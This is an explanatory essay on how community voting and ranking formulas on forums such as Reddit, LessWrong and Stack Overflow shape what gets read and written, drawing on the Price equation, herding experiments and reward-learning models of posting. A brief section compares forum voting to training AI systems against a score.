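# Ranking systems as optimisers: how community voting shapes what people write

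## How votes become a ranking

A voting forum is a website that uses its members' votes on one another's posts to order the page. The best known is Reddit, which consists of many thousands of topic communities called subreddits. Others include Hacker News and Lobsters, both mainly for programmers, and LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. Writers can also see from the votes how readers received a post, which may affect what they write next.

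Suppose Ana posts a guide to repairing a gear hub on a cycling forum at eight in the morning. At first, only the few people who browse the newest posts see it. Four of them upvote it and one downvotes it. A post's *score* is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so hers is 3. The software puts the score, and usually the post's age, into a formula called the *ranking rule* and sorts the page by the result. The guide now ranks above other morning posts with scores of 1 or 2, so more people open it, and some of them vote. By evening its score is 100. If two of the four early upvoters had downvoted it instead, its early score would have been −1, and many of the people who later liked it would probably never have seen it.

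The guide also adds about a hundred to Ana's *karma*, the running total of votes a writer has received. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, calls its version reputation. The guide will drop off the front page in a day or so, but the karma will stay on her profile.

### Design choices

Forums differ in what they let a vote express. Subtracting downvotes from upvotes loses information, because a post with 50 votes each way gets the same score as a post with no votes. *Improving on the Karma System*, an essay proposing a new voting scheme for LessWrong, lists this among ten faults of karma. Another is that a downvote feels bad and may put people off posting. A forum with only upvotes avoids that problem, but a post readers disliked gets the same count as one they skipped.

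A single score also has to represent several judgements. A reader may find a comment well argued and still think it wrong, so LessWrong gives comments a second vote, for agreement, that doesn't affect karma. The main score is still a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want, which here is something like quality.

A visible score guides readers, but it may also sway their votes. *Improving on the Karma System* suggests that highly upvoted posts may attract further upvotes simply because they already have many. Hacker News shows a comment's points only to the person who wrote it, and Reddit lets moderators hide comment scores for a while after posting. Both measures weaken the score's influence on voters, but the writer still eventually learns the result.

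Reddit counts every vote equally, while LessWrong gives more weight to votes from members with more karma, so people whose earlier writing did well have more say over what does well next. A more thorough version, eigenkarma, would base a member's standing on upvotes from members who themselves have high standing. That definition is circular, but linear algebra can solve it, much as Google's PageRank scores a web page by the links it gets from other high-scoring pages. Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuilding of LessWrong in 2017, thought this would make karma somewhat less effective as a reward, because points would drift whenever the web of trust shifted and writers could no longer match a change in their points to somebody's vote.

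Karma can also give members privileges. Hacker News withholds the downvote button until a member has enough of it. According to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026), karma on Reddit began as a filter against spam and trolls, but many communities now use it to decide automatically who may post, which keeps out genuine newcomers. Reddit is keeping karma, but in August 2026 it said it wanted moderators to rely less on karma and account age and more on its own abuse detection. It is also widening a test of Rules Hub, a set of tools that use language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rules. Where members need karma to take part, newcomers have a practical reason to write whatever will earn it.

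### Reddit's "hot" formula

Reddit opened its code to the public in 2008, as Linux Pro Magazine's *Reddit Closing Doors to Open Source* recounts, and later archived it. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to 17 October 2017. The code included the rule behind the "hot" ordering, the one Reddit used for its front page. In the later of its two public versions the rule is:

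hot = sign × log₁₀(|score|) + (submission time in seconds) ÷ 45,000

The formula measures time from 8 December 2005. The sign is +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one, and scores of 1, 0 and −1 all add nothing. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post submitted 12.5 hours after another starts one point ahead, and the older post needs ten times the newer one's score to rank equally. Ana's guide, with its 100 votes, ties at half past eight in the evening with a new post that has 10. By nine the next morning, a new post with a score of 1 matches it.

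Surviving copies of the code use these constants. *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*, by mbillard, reproduces the older version, and Blender, the 3D-graphics project, adapted the later one for its own site. mitodl's *Sorting*, notes on a copy of Reddit's code that MIT maintains, gives the same rate, with a tenfold increase in score offsetting 12.5 hours of age.

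The logarithm makes early votes count far more than late ones. Raising a post's score from 1 to 10 lifts it as much as raising it from 10 to 100, or from 1,000 to 10,000. Among popular posts, age therefore easily outweighs votes. Olson (2014), in *The window of virality on Reddit*, begins by asking why a post with a score of 4,000 sits below one with 3,000. Under the formula, this happens once the higher-scoring post is about 94 minutes older.

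A negative score used to push a post much further down the ranking. In the version that mbillard copied, the sign of the score multiplied the time term, not the logarithm. mbillard dates a change in the rule to 12 January 2014, when the time term had grown to about 5,700 points. A new post whose score fell from 1 to −1 would have dropped from roughly +5,700 points to −5,700, below every post on the site with a positive score, however old. Under the later version, Ana's guide at −1 would have ranked level with a post from the same minute with a score of 1.

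Why should this formula, of all formulas, work? Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, tried to get to it from first principles. Suppose a visitor reloads the page at random moments, every *S* seconds on average. The chance that she has not yet seen a story *t* seconds old is then e^(−t/S). Give a new story she likes a value of +1, a new story she dislikes −1, and anything she has already seen 0. With *U* upvotes and *D* downvotes, the story's expected value comes to

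(U − D) ÷ (U + D + 2) × e^(−t/S)

and taking the logarithm, which leaves the order of stories unchanged, gives

ln(U − D) − ln(U + D + 2) − t/S

For positive scores, Reddit's rule has the first and last of these terms, with *S* equal to 19,543 seconds, or 5.43 hours. It leaves out the current time because only differences between posts matter. Old posts keep their value, and new ones start with higher values. Reddit's rule lacks the middle term, which turns a margin of votes into a proportion. It therefore ranks a post with 1,000 upvotes and 800 downvotes above a post of the same age with 150 upvotes and no downvotes, because the first has a margin of 200 and the second 150. Under Miller's formula, their values when new would be 0.11 and 0.99. So even a rule that comes close to serving a reasonable aim can reward a particular kind of post, in this case one that gets many people to vote, whichever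 way they vote.

Other forums use different formulas. Lobsters also counts votes logarithmically against age, but a story starts from a base that depends on its topic tag and on who submitted it (Raykar, 2026). Lemmy, free software for running Reddit-like forums, divides the logarithm of the score by a power of the post's age, and one of its orderings counts age from the latest comment, within a two-day limit. Miller's *Ranking News Items With Upvotes* develops a separate model for sites without downvotes. In one of its cases, a story needs 38.5 per cent more upvotes within the hour to keep its rank value.

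### The Wilson lower bound

Age matters less inside a discussion, where a good reply stays good for as long as people read the thread. The difficulty there is that some comments have hundreds of votes and others three. Ranking by share of upvotes would put a comment with 5 out of 5 above one with 90 out of 100, on very thin evidence. Reddit's "Best" ordering instead used the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard statistical range for a proportion. The idea is to treat the votes so far as a sample of the votes the comment might get from everybody, work out which approval rates are plausible given that sample, and rank by the lowest of them. With *p* for the share of upvotes, *n* for the number of votes, and *z* set to 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the bound is

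[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 90 upvotes out of 100 votes this gives about 0.83, and for 5 out of 5 about 0.57, so the comment with ten downvotes ranks higher. A comment with no downvotes would need 19 upvotes to overtake it. A lower confidence level narrows the gap but doesn't change the order: with *z* at 1.28, the figures are 0.85 and 0.75.

pamelafox, in *Hotlist algorithm*, warns programmers against using the bound on a site without downvotes. The formula shows why. If every vote is an upvote, *p* is always 1, the bound shrinks to n ÷ (n + z²), and the page is simply in order of vote count. There is a complaint about comment sections with downvotes as well: Lemmy's developers say that Reddit's comment ordering makes a thread a race to comment early and rewards repetitive comments. The bound corrects for having few votes. It does nothing about who happened to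 be reading when the votes came in, or about other errors in the votes themselves.

### Reddit's ranking since the code closed

Outsiders now have to infer Reddit's ranking rules from its behaviour. Chan, Choi and colleagues did this in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026) for r/popular, a feed of the site's most active posts that was the same for everyone. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed 10,000 of them. Posts stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average.

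Recent activity best predicted whether a post would stay in the top 50. Among posts alike in the other respects Chan and colleagues measured, twice as many votes in the past ten minutes went with 161 per cent higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next reading. Twice as many comments in total went with 92 per cent higher odds, twice the age with 39 per cent lower odds, and twice the score with 48 per cent lower odds. The team calls the score result counterintuitive and suspects some influence it did not measure; its models left most of the variation unexplained. The result does not show that upvotes hurt a post. One plausible explanation is that, when two posts are gathering votes at the same speed, the one with the higher score got more of its votes earlier and is past its peak.

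The team also tried to separate cause from correlation by matching posts that were similar up to a given moment and then diverged. Posts that drew more than 11 comments in ten minutes had about 11 per cent higher odds of moving up next. Climbing at least one place raised the rate of new comments by 8 per cent, and climbing five or more raised it by 10 per cent. Comments and rank therefore seem to increase each other, though the effect of comments on rank is less certain. The matching accounted for age, title, rank and past comments but not votes, so a burst of readers who both voted and commented could have produced the same pattern.

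The old formula has no term for comments, so these results suggest that Reddit had moved some way from it by 2022. It has since moved further. In December 2025, chief executive Steve Huffman announced that r/popular would stop being the default feed, saying that it "sucks" and mostly reflects the tastes of the most active users (The Express Tribune, *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds*, 2025). In October 2026, Reddit began splitting its homepage in two. One half mixes posts from communities the reader has joined with recommendations based on interests and activity (Slashdot, *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed*, 2026). The other shows only posts from joined communities (Bell, *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations*, 2026). On a personalised page, a post no longer has the same position for everyone. Votes still matter elsewhere on the site. An audit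 found that Reddit's AI search chose formal, highly upvoted comments more often, and comments in the language of personal experience less often (Southern, *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds*, 2026).

### Training against a score

People who write about voting forums sometimes compare them to the training of AI systems. In training, a system produces some outputs, and a *fitness function*, which is any measure used to decide what to keep or strengthen, scores each one. The engineers' software then adjusts the system slightly to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. In a language model, each adjustment is a small change to a great many internal numbers, and the cycle may run many thousands of times.

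In a toy example, a program opens half its posts with a question and half with a statement. Questions score 8 on average and statements 4. After each round, a procedure outside the program multiplies the probability of each opening by its average score, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one. The share of posts that open with a question rises from 50 per cent to 67, then 80, then 89. The program contains only the two probabilities and never works out what would score well, but it ends up writing almost exactly as it would if it were trying for a high score.

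### Three ways a score can change writing

A similar drift can happen on a forum in more than one way. *Selection* changes what the community contains, even if no individual writes differently, because readers see, or the site keeps, some posts and writers more than others. *Improving on the Karma System* describes a likely case, in which LessWrong's reputation for harshness, made worse by downvotes, keeps some good writers away and so changes the mix of people who remain.

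*Reinforcement* is a change within one writer, caused by the response to that writer's earlier posts. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gurjar and colleagues of social media users who had a post go viral. Afterwards these users posted more often, and their new posts became more like the viral one. A habit strengthened by success would produce this pattern, but so would a deliberate attempt to repeat the success, and the posts alone are not enough to tell which it was.

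In *strategic writing*, a person deliberately chooses what to write because he or she expects it to score well. The LessWrong essay gives an example from its author's own experience of writing in public. The author keeps having the thought that people will only skim a wall of text: "You need to make it shorter and snappier." This thought comes before anyone has voted, and whether the author acts on it depends on a prediction of what readers will do.

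Suppose that after a year the front page of Ana's cycling forum consists almost entirely of short, snappy repair guides. People who wrote long guides may have given up and left. Or the writers who stayed may have gradually written shorter guides because those were well received, without giving it much thought. Or they may have studied the front page and decided to write short guides. A visitor would see the same page in each case, and might well say that everyone there, or perhaps the forum itself, was seeking votes. If votes have shaped writing so that it scores well, does that show that the writer, or the ranking system, is pursuing the score?

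## Selection: what sorting by votes does when no writer changes

Suppose that every writer on Ana's cycling forum has one fixed way of writing and neither learns from votes nor tries to win them. The forum can still change character. The ranking rule may give some posts far more readers than others, so that what visitors see differs from what members write (selection among posts). The mix of writers may also change, because some give up, some post more often and some move to another forum (selection among writers).

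Selection among posts can happen within hours, and it is easy to undo. If the forum began showing posts in random order, visitors would see the full range of its writing again the same day. Selection among writers takes weeks or months, and a new ranking rule would not bring back the people who had left. The two kinds of selection can also favour different things. Readers' upvotes might fill the front page with long repair guides while the people who write them tire of the work and quit.

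Nobody has to intend either result. A reader who upvotes a heated reply may just have liked it, and a writer who quits because nobody answers her isn't trying to leave the forum to more combative people.

### The Price equation

A forum can become more combative because its writers change or because different people now do most of the writing. An equation that George Price found in evolutionary biology separates these two effects exactly, by splitting any change in an average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from everything else. Gardner (2020) derives it in a few lines in *Price's equation made clear*.

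For a forum, let *z* be some trait of a writer, such as how combative her posts are on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Δ*z* be the change in that trait between an earlier and a later period. Her fitness, *w*, is her share of all posts in the later period divided by her share in the earlier one, so a writer with a *w* of 2 has doubled her share. Then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

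E is an average over writers, weighted by their share of the earlier posts. Cov is the covariance, E(w × z) − E(w) × E(z), which is positive when writers with a high *z* tend to have a high *w*. Gardner defines selection as this covariance. The other term, which biologists call transmission, adds up the changes within writers, each weighted by that writer's *w*.

Suppose ten people post once each in January. Five are mild writers with a combativeness of 0.2 and five are combative writers with 0.6, so the average is 0.4. In June the mild writers again post once each, but the combative writers post three times each. Fifteen of the twenty posts now come from combative writers, and the average over posts is 0.5, though no writer's combativeness has changed. Each mild writer's share of posts has fallen from a tenth to a twentieth, so *w* in the equation is 0.5 for mild writers and, by the same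 calculation, 1.5 for combative ones. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.5 and the product of the two averages is 1 × 0.4, so the covariance is 0.1.

If everyone also becomes 0.05 more combative, the average reaches 0.55. An observer who saw only the posts would know that combativeness had risen by 0.15. One who could match the posts to their writers would know that 0.10 of this came from selection and 0.05 from changes within writers. It also matters who changes, because a shift in people who post a lot moves the average further:

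| Between January and June | Selection | Change within writers | June average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combative writers post three times as much | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same, and everyone shifts by 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| The same, but only combative writers shift | 0.10 | 0.0375 | 0.5375 |
| The same, but only mild writers shift | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.5125 |

The same arithmetic applies to selection among posts when we count readers instead of posts. If the ten January posts stay the same but the ranking rule gives each combative post three times as many readers as each mild one, the average over what people wrote is still 0.4, but the average over what people read is 0.5.

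The selection term also equals the variance of *z* times the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating *w* to *z*, which in the example is 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.1. Selection therefore slows as it reduces the variance. If the combative writers keep tripling their output relative to the mild ones every six months, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and then to 0.59. It can never pass 0.6, because nobody on the forum is more combative than that. With a fixed set of unchanging writers, selection can make existing ways of writing more or less common, but it cannot produce a new one.

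Some critics think the equation is empty because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child who doesn't yet know how football is won needs to hear exactly this, and that the equation is used to define selection, not to predict it. The critics' point still matters for a forum. The 0.10 in the example shows that combative writers increased their share of the posts, but not that votes were the reason. Those writers may have had more free time, or there may have been an election in May. The other term also combines several causes. It would include learning from votes, deliberate attempts to win them, and any general rise in bad temper over the summer.

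Whether a change counts as selection also depends on the units chosen. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* lists learning from reward among the processes that researchers have described with equations of this type. If the units are one writer's habits, a habit that she comes to use more often has been selected, but an equation whose units are the forum's writers would count the same event as change within writers. In this reference, the units of selection are posts and writers.

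Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, applied the equation to 14,859 real online communities, each a Minecraft server. Each server's administrators install small programs that enforce rules. Over two years, selection strongly favoured rules that give administrators more control, because the more successful servers tended to have them. Other changes made the same rules rarer, and a simple count would have shown only the net result. The paper calls these other changes stochastic, which seems too strong, since they include anything administrators did on purpose. The study also left out about 70,000 servers that did not last a month, so it missed any selection among servers that failed early.

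### Random first votes

Votes can change a forum's character only if scores correlate with some trait of the posts. Voters may not have read the text, so that trait need not be something they like about it. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) cites a finding by Glenski and colleagues that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on. If so, votes on links select mainly for titles.

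A high score may also be partly due to earlier votes. Comparing posts cannot show how much, because a post that gets upvotes both early and late may just be good. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore assigned some votes at random on a news site similar to Reddit, which they could not name. Over five months, they gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

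The next viewer of a comment with the extra upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the next viewer of an untouched comment. On average, comments with the extra upvote finished with scores 25 per cent higher. Aral gives the site's mean score as 1.9 in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, so a typical comment gained about half a point. The effect was more noticeable among high scores, as these comments were 30 per cent more likely to reach a score of 10. The downvotes had no lasting effect. They attracted further downvotes, but they attracted even more upvotes from people who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly.

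Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that this site listed comments by time, so an extra vote could not move a comment up the page. People must have been responding to the score they saw. An early upvote might have attracted more generous voters or made the same voters more generous. The team could check this because it could follow the same users across many comments. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports little sign that different kinds of people turned up to vote. Instead, the share of upvotes rose within groups of similar users. More people also voted, which raised scores further because most votes on the site are upvotes.

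MIT News reports that upvotes attracted more upvotes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Friends of a comment's author were also quicker to follow an early upvote and to offset a downvote with upvotes, which gives well-connected writers some protection against downvotes.

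Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, where votes do affect position. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked a new post every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with comments on fast-rising posts. Four days later, they recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes. Their data covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

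| Effect on the average final score | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | no lasting effect |
| Posts on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | no clear change | −37% |

For posts, Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain mostly to visibility. This is plausible, because early votes counted most in Reddit's old "hot" formula. Going from a score of 1 to 2 lifted a post as much as submitting it 3 hours and 46 minutes later would have. An upvoted post was also 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000, but this figure is less reliable than the averages because so few posts score that high.

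Their explanation for the comments is more of a guess. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a long thread one downvote might be enough to hide a comment. They could not check this because they had not recorded where the comments stood on the page. The averages need careful reading because a few enormous scores dominate them. The gain for upvoted posts became statistically clear only after the pair dropped the top 1 per cent of scores or used tests suited to lopsided data. With those tests, there was also a small difference for upvoted comments.

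Evidence from studies that added no votes points the same way. Dev and colleagues cite a study by Gilbert, who found that Reddit users had overlooked 52 per cent of the most popular links the first time somebody submitted them. The link was the same each time, but the time of day, the title and the first few voters may have differed. Dev and colleagues also describe GuessTheKarma, an online game in which people chose between images in 400 pairs without seeing scores or rankings. Reddit scores predicted their choices poorly, although the players may not share the tastes of the communities that had voted on the images.

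Herding probably distorts ratings less when voters can learn about quality elsewhere. *Culling the herd* (2016), a randomised experiment with likes on a video-on-demand service, offers tentative evidence for this. People can read reviews of a film before they rent it, but forum posts rarely have reviews.

### Position and reputation

Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, sorts answers by score by default. An answer that gets early upvotes therefore has a higher visible score and a higher place on the page, and it may also be a better answer. Dev and colleagues tried to separate these factors using about 1.9 million answers from three of the network's sites, on English, mathematics and computing.

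The team needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that affects an answer's early votes and position but has no other connection with its later votes. They used the answer's timing, meaning how soon it came after the question and how many answers came before it. An early answer has longer to collect votes before the others arrive, whatever its quality. If answers that got a head start only by being early go on to collect more votes, the head start is presumably the cause. The team measured each answer's score and position once the first 5 per cent of the votes on a question's answers were in, and estimated how both affected the remaining votes.

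Early votes increased later ones, but a simple regression overstated their influence by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Roughly half of the apparent effect therefore came from something else, most likely the quality of the answer. The regression understated the effect of position by a factor of 1.9 on the English site and 1.4 on the computing site, while on the mathematics site it nearly agreed with Dev and colleagues' estimate. In an earlier experiment that they cite, Hogg and Lerman found that showing people earlier votes affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did.

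Votes can also depend on who wrote the answer. Stack Exchange displays gold, silver and bronze badges next to an answer, many of them earned through votes. Good writers will have more badges and also write better answers, so the team again needed differences in badges that had little to do with skill. It used the popularity of the questions a person had answered before, since the same answer earns more votes under a question that many people visit. Gold badges raised the score of later answers by 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as a simple regression indicated. The numerical reputation score had only a small effect. A writer whose earlier answers happened to be on popular questions therefore gets extra votes for the same text, which is one way selection among posts can become an advantage for particular writers.

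All of this depends on the assumption, which no data can confirm, that timing affects later votes only through early votes and position. People who know the subject well may answer sooner, in which case early answers would also be better. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the answerer's reputation to reduce this problem, but accept that reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise.

The studies don't establish what percentage of a score comes from the text. In the experiments, one random vote usually changed the average result by between 5 and 37 per cent, or not at all, whereas scores on Reddit range from below zero to many thousands. A single early vote therefore can't account for most of the difference between a popular post and an unpopular one. But at least half of the posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes. At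 that level, one friend's upvote can affect the score as much as everyone else's votes combined. The score of one ordinary post is therefore weak evidence of what readers thought of it. The average over many posts by the same writer is better evidence, though badges and friends can still distort it.

Random first votes make scores noisy, but they are as likely to favour a mild post as a combative one, so over many posts they add nothing to the covariance. Real first votes, however, come from the few people who browse new posts. If those people enjoy combative writing, later voters who follow their lead will favour it too. The effect of one vote is small. Suppose early voters upvote 60 per cent of combative posts and downvote the rest, but upvote only 40 per cent of mild posts and downvote the rest. If scores would otherwise be equal, and votes have the effects that Glenski and Weninger measured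 for Reddit posts, the forum's average combativeness, weighted by score, would rise from 0.4 to 0.403. Several early votes in a row might have a larger effect, but most of the selection would still have to come from later voters who liked combative posts themselves.

### Writers who move

A person who gets no response in one community can try another. In *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, Das and Lavoie (2014) studied 174,783 posts and comments by 1,696 Reddit users and found that users who received more replies in a community were more likely to post there again. They then built a model to test whether feedback helps predict where people post. In the model, each user has a propensity for every community, and the probability of choosing a community is proportional to that propensity. After each post, all the user's propensities shrink a little, so that old experiences count for less. The propensity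 for the community where the user posted then increases by a reward that depends on the post's replies and votes. A small part of the reward also goes to the user's original interests, which keeps the user from settling permanently on a single community.

Suppose Ana starts with a propensity of 1 for the cycling community and 1 for a gardening one. She posts about gear hubs in the cycling community. Both propensities shrink to 0.9, and the response to her post adds 0.5 to the one for cycling. Ignoring the part that goes to her original interests, her propensity is now 1.4 for cycling and 0.9 for gardening, so the chance that she posts in the cycling community next is 61 per cent. If nobody had responded, it would have stayed at 50 per cent.

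The full model predicted users' next choices significantly better than versions without learning or a projection of each user's past habits. The paper also simulated a new community in which a small group of planted users posted and gave feedback for 200 rounds. In some runs the community never caught on, in some it faded after the planted users stopped, and in others it kept going without them.

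Ana has learned where to post, but her guides have not changed. For the gardening community, which has lost a writer, this is selection. If its members mostly ignore long guides and reply to arguments, it will gradually fill up with people who like to argue. The data do not prove that the feedback caused the moves, because Das and Lavoie did not assign replies or votes at random. A keen cyclist would probably write posts that cyclists answer and return to the cycling community regardless of the feedback. Their model also assumes that the user will post somewhere on Reddit, so it does not cover people who leave the site.

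### New users and Reddit's polarisation

Gardner's derivation of the Price equation links every member of the later group to one member of the earlier group. A person who joined the forum in March has no January posts to compare with, so the equation needs a separate term for newcomers, which can be large. Political discussion on Reddit became much more polarised during 2016, and Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, worked out how much of the change came from people new to that discussion.

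The researchers used all 5.1 billion comments posted on Reddit by the end of 2018, but ignored the wording. They placed two communities close together if similar sets of people commented in both. They then drew a line from r/democrats to r/Conservative, averaged it with the lines between nine similar pairs, and used the result to give every community a position between left and right. They checked these positions against communities that state a political side in their descriptions, and the two matched closely. They measured polarisation as the average distance of political comments from the middle, in standard deviations, giving each comment the position of the community where it appeared.

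From 2012 to the end of 2015, the measure stayed between 1.08 and 1.28. It reached 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the presidential election, and stayed at or above 1.44 for the next two years. Few individuals moved far towards the extremes. Before 2016, between 1.9 and 3.3 per cent of users moved a full standard deviation in that direction over twelve months, and at the peak the share was 11.3 per cent.

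People who first commented in a political community in 2016 wrote 38 per cent of that year's political comments. Some were new to Reddit, and others had used it before but not to discuss politics. The actual rise in polarisation was 2.17 times what it would have been if this group had been only as polarised as the 2015 average, so they account for about 54 per cent of the rise. This also means their polarisation was nearly twice as far above the 2015 average as that of users who were already there.

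The remaining 46 per cent came from existing users, but not necessarily because they changed their minds. Waller and Anderson averaged over comments, so this figure would also rise if the most extreme existing users commented more, as the combative writers did in the worked example. Only a small share of people moved far, which suggests that this may have happened, though many smaller moves could produce the same total.

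Waller and Anderson did not examine the role of votes in this polarisation. If upvotes had slowly drawn people towards the extremes, we would expect users who had been on the site longer to be more extreme, but they were not. Users moved at the same time, around the time of the election, regardless of how long they had been on the site. The whole increase came from the right, where large communities such as r/The_Donald were growing. Votes may still have helped newcomers find those communities. The measure also cannot detect changes in how somebody writes, so a user who stayed in the same communities but became harsher every year would appear unchanged.

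## Reinforcement: whether writers repeat what was upvoted

Ana writes two kinds of bike repair guide: long ones with photographs and short ones that only list the steps. If a long guide gets many upvotes and she writes more long guides as a result, the votes have reinforced long guides. This can happen without her noticing the change or having any opinion about what cyclists like to read.

### A rule for learning from scores

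Psychologists often model this kind of learning with an expectation for each kind of action, which every new result corrects a little:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (score received − old expectation)

The gap in brackets is the *prediction error*. The *learning rate*, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the gap carries over into the new expectation.

A second formula turns expectations into choices. In one common version, the chance that Ana's next guide is a long one is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/5)), where *d* is how much more she expects from a long guide than from a short one. The 5 determines how strongly she favours the kind she expects more from. Suppose she has a learning rate of 0.2 and starts by expecting 10 from each kind, which makes the chance 50 per cent.

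| Guide | Score | Expected | Prediction error | New expectation for that kind | Chance the next is long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 10 | +30 | 16 | 77% |
| Short | 5 | 10 | −5 | 9 | 80% |
| Long | 12 | 16 | −4 | 15.2 | 78% |

The third guide scored higher than Ana had expected at the start, but by then she expected 16, so the lower score made her slightly less likely to write another long guide. Under this rule, a response has to be better than expected to encourage more of the same, whereas in Das and Lavoie's model of where Reddit users post, any good response made a community more attractive.

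The rule also gives a reason newcomers might react more strongly. If the learning rate is 1 divided by the number of posts so far, a writer's expectation is the average of her past scores. When she expects 10 and scores 40, her expectation rises by 10 if it is her third post, but by only 0.1 if it is her three-hundredth.

This process can only reinforce kinds of post that Ana has already tried. Researchers call sticking to what has worked best so far "exploitation" and trying something else "exploration". If Ana never explores, she won't find out that readers would have preferred a video.

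### Likes and the timing of posts

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) fitted a learning model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The action in the model is how long somebody waits before posting again.

Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means missing the likes that another post would have brought. In a simple version of this trade-off, a gap of τ between posts means *C* ÷ τ in effort and *R* × τ in missed likes, where *R* is the average rate of likes. The total is lowest when τ equals √(*C* ÷ *R*), so somebody whose rate of likes quadruples should halve the gap. In the fitted model, the prediction error after each post shifts the user's typical gap a little and also updates the estimate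 of *R*, so users don't have to calculate the best gap.

For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, this model described the timing of posts better than one in which each person has a fixed typical gap between posts. When a user's estimated rate of likes was high, the gaps were about 18 per cent shorter than when it was low, a difference of around eight hours. On the three forums, they were between 8 and 18 per cent shorter. People varied a good deal. The team sorted them into four groups, one of which hardly responded to likes.

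Some of this could happen without learning. A gardener may post more often in June because there is more to photograph, and get more likes then because the garden looks better. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each meme received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, so likes affect how soon people post.

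Neither the model nor the experiment shows whether likes affect what people post. The model treats posting like a rat pressing a single lever, so it covers only when people post. It could perfectly fit someone who posted photos of the same flower bed for two years. In the experiment, the software assigned likes at random, regardless of the meme, so participants could not learn which memes people preferred.

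A fixed gap is also an easy model to beat. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) made a harder comparison, fitting seven models to data from 2,696 Twitter users. One was a pure habit model, in which people keep up their recent pace regardless of likes. A mixture of habit and reward learning fitted best, and the people who posted most often showed more signs of habit. This model, too, covers only the pace of posting. If it is right, the people who write most of a forum's posts may be among those whose pace depends least on recent votes.

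### What one upvote does

*Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025) reports an experiment on Stack Overflow that ran from August 2023 to January 2024. Jiang followed 12,182 people who had recently answered a question and gave a randomly chosen group of them one anonymous upvote each, which added 10 points to their reputation. The upvote made people about 15 per cent more likely to answer another question and raised the number of answers they wrote over the next three weeks by about 6 per cent. The gap between the two groups was still there four months later.

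People with little or moderate experience responded most, as the learning rule would predict if newcomers have higher learning rates. People whose answers received the extra vote wrote more answers and comments but not noticeably more questions, so at this coarse level they did repeat what readers had upvoted. The overall quality of their answers and the effort they put into them stayed about the same.

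An upvote on Stack Overflow shows approval and also brings a person closer to new privileges. The effect was slightly larger for people the vote had moved closer to their next privilege, so some of the extra answers may reflect a decision to earn points. But the vote also encouraged people it had just carried past one threshold, who were now further from the next, which suggests that approval mattered too.

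Larger rewards don't seem to have proportionally larger effects. Srinivasan (2023) found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month. In a separate experiment on Reddit, he used bots to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts, and the people who received them also posted more. The first few responses had the greatest effect, and later ones had less and less. A writer's first upvotes may therefore influence her more than the hundreds that follow on a successful post.

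### The Gold Award experiment

Researchers have to compare the text of writers' posts to learn whether they repeat themselves after a success. Burtch, He and colleagues did this in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), using Reddit's Gold Award, a badge that any user could buy and attach to someone else's post. Over two months, they anonymously gave the award to 905 users' posts, chosen at random. According to Bauer College of Business' *How Do We Manage the Crowd?* (2021), the experiment took place in a novel-writing community, where people post their own fiction.

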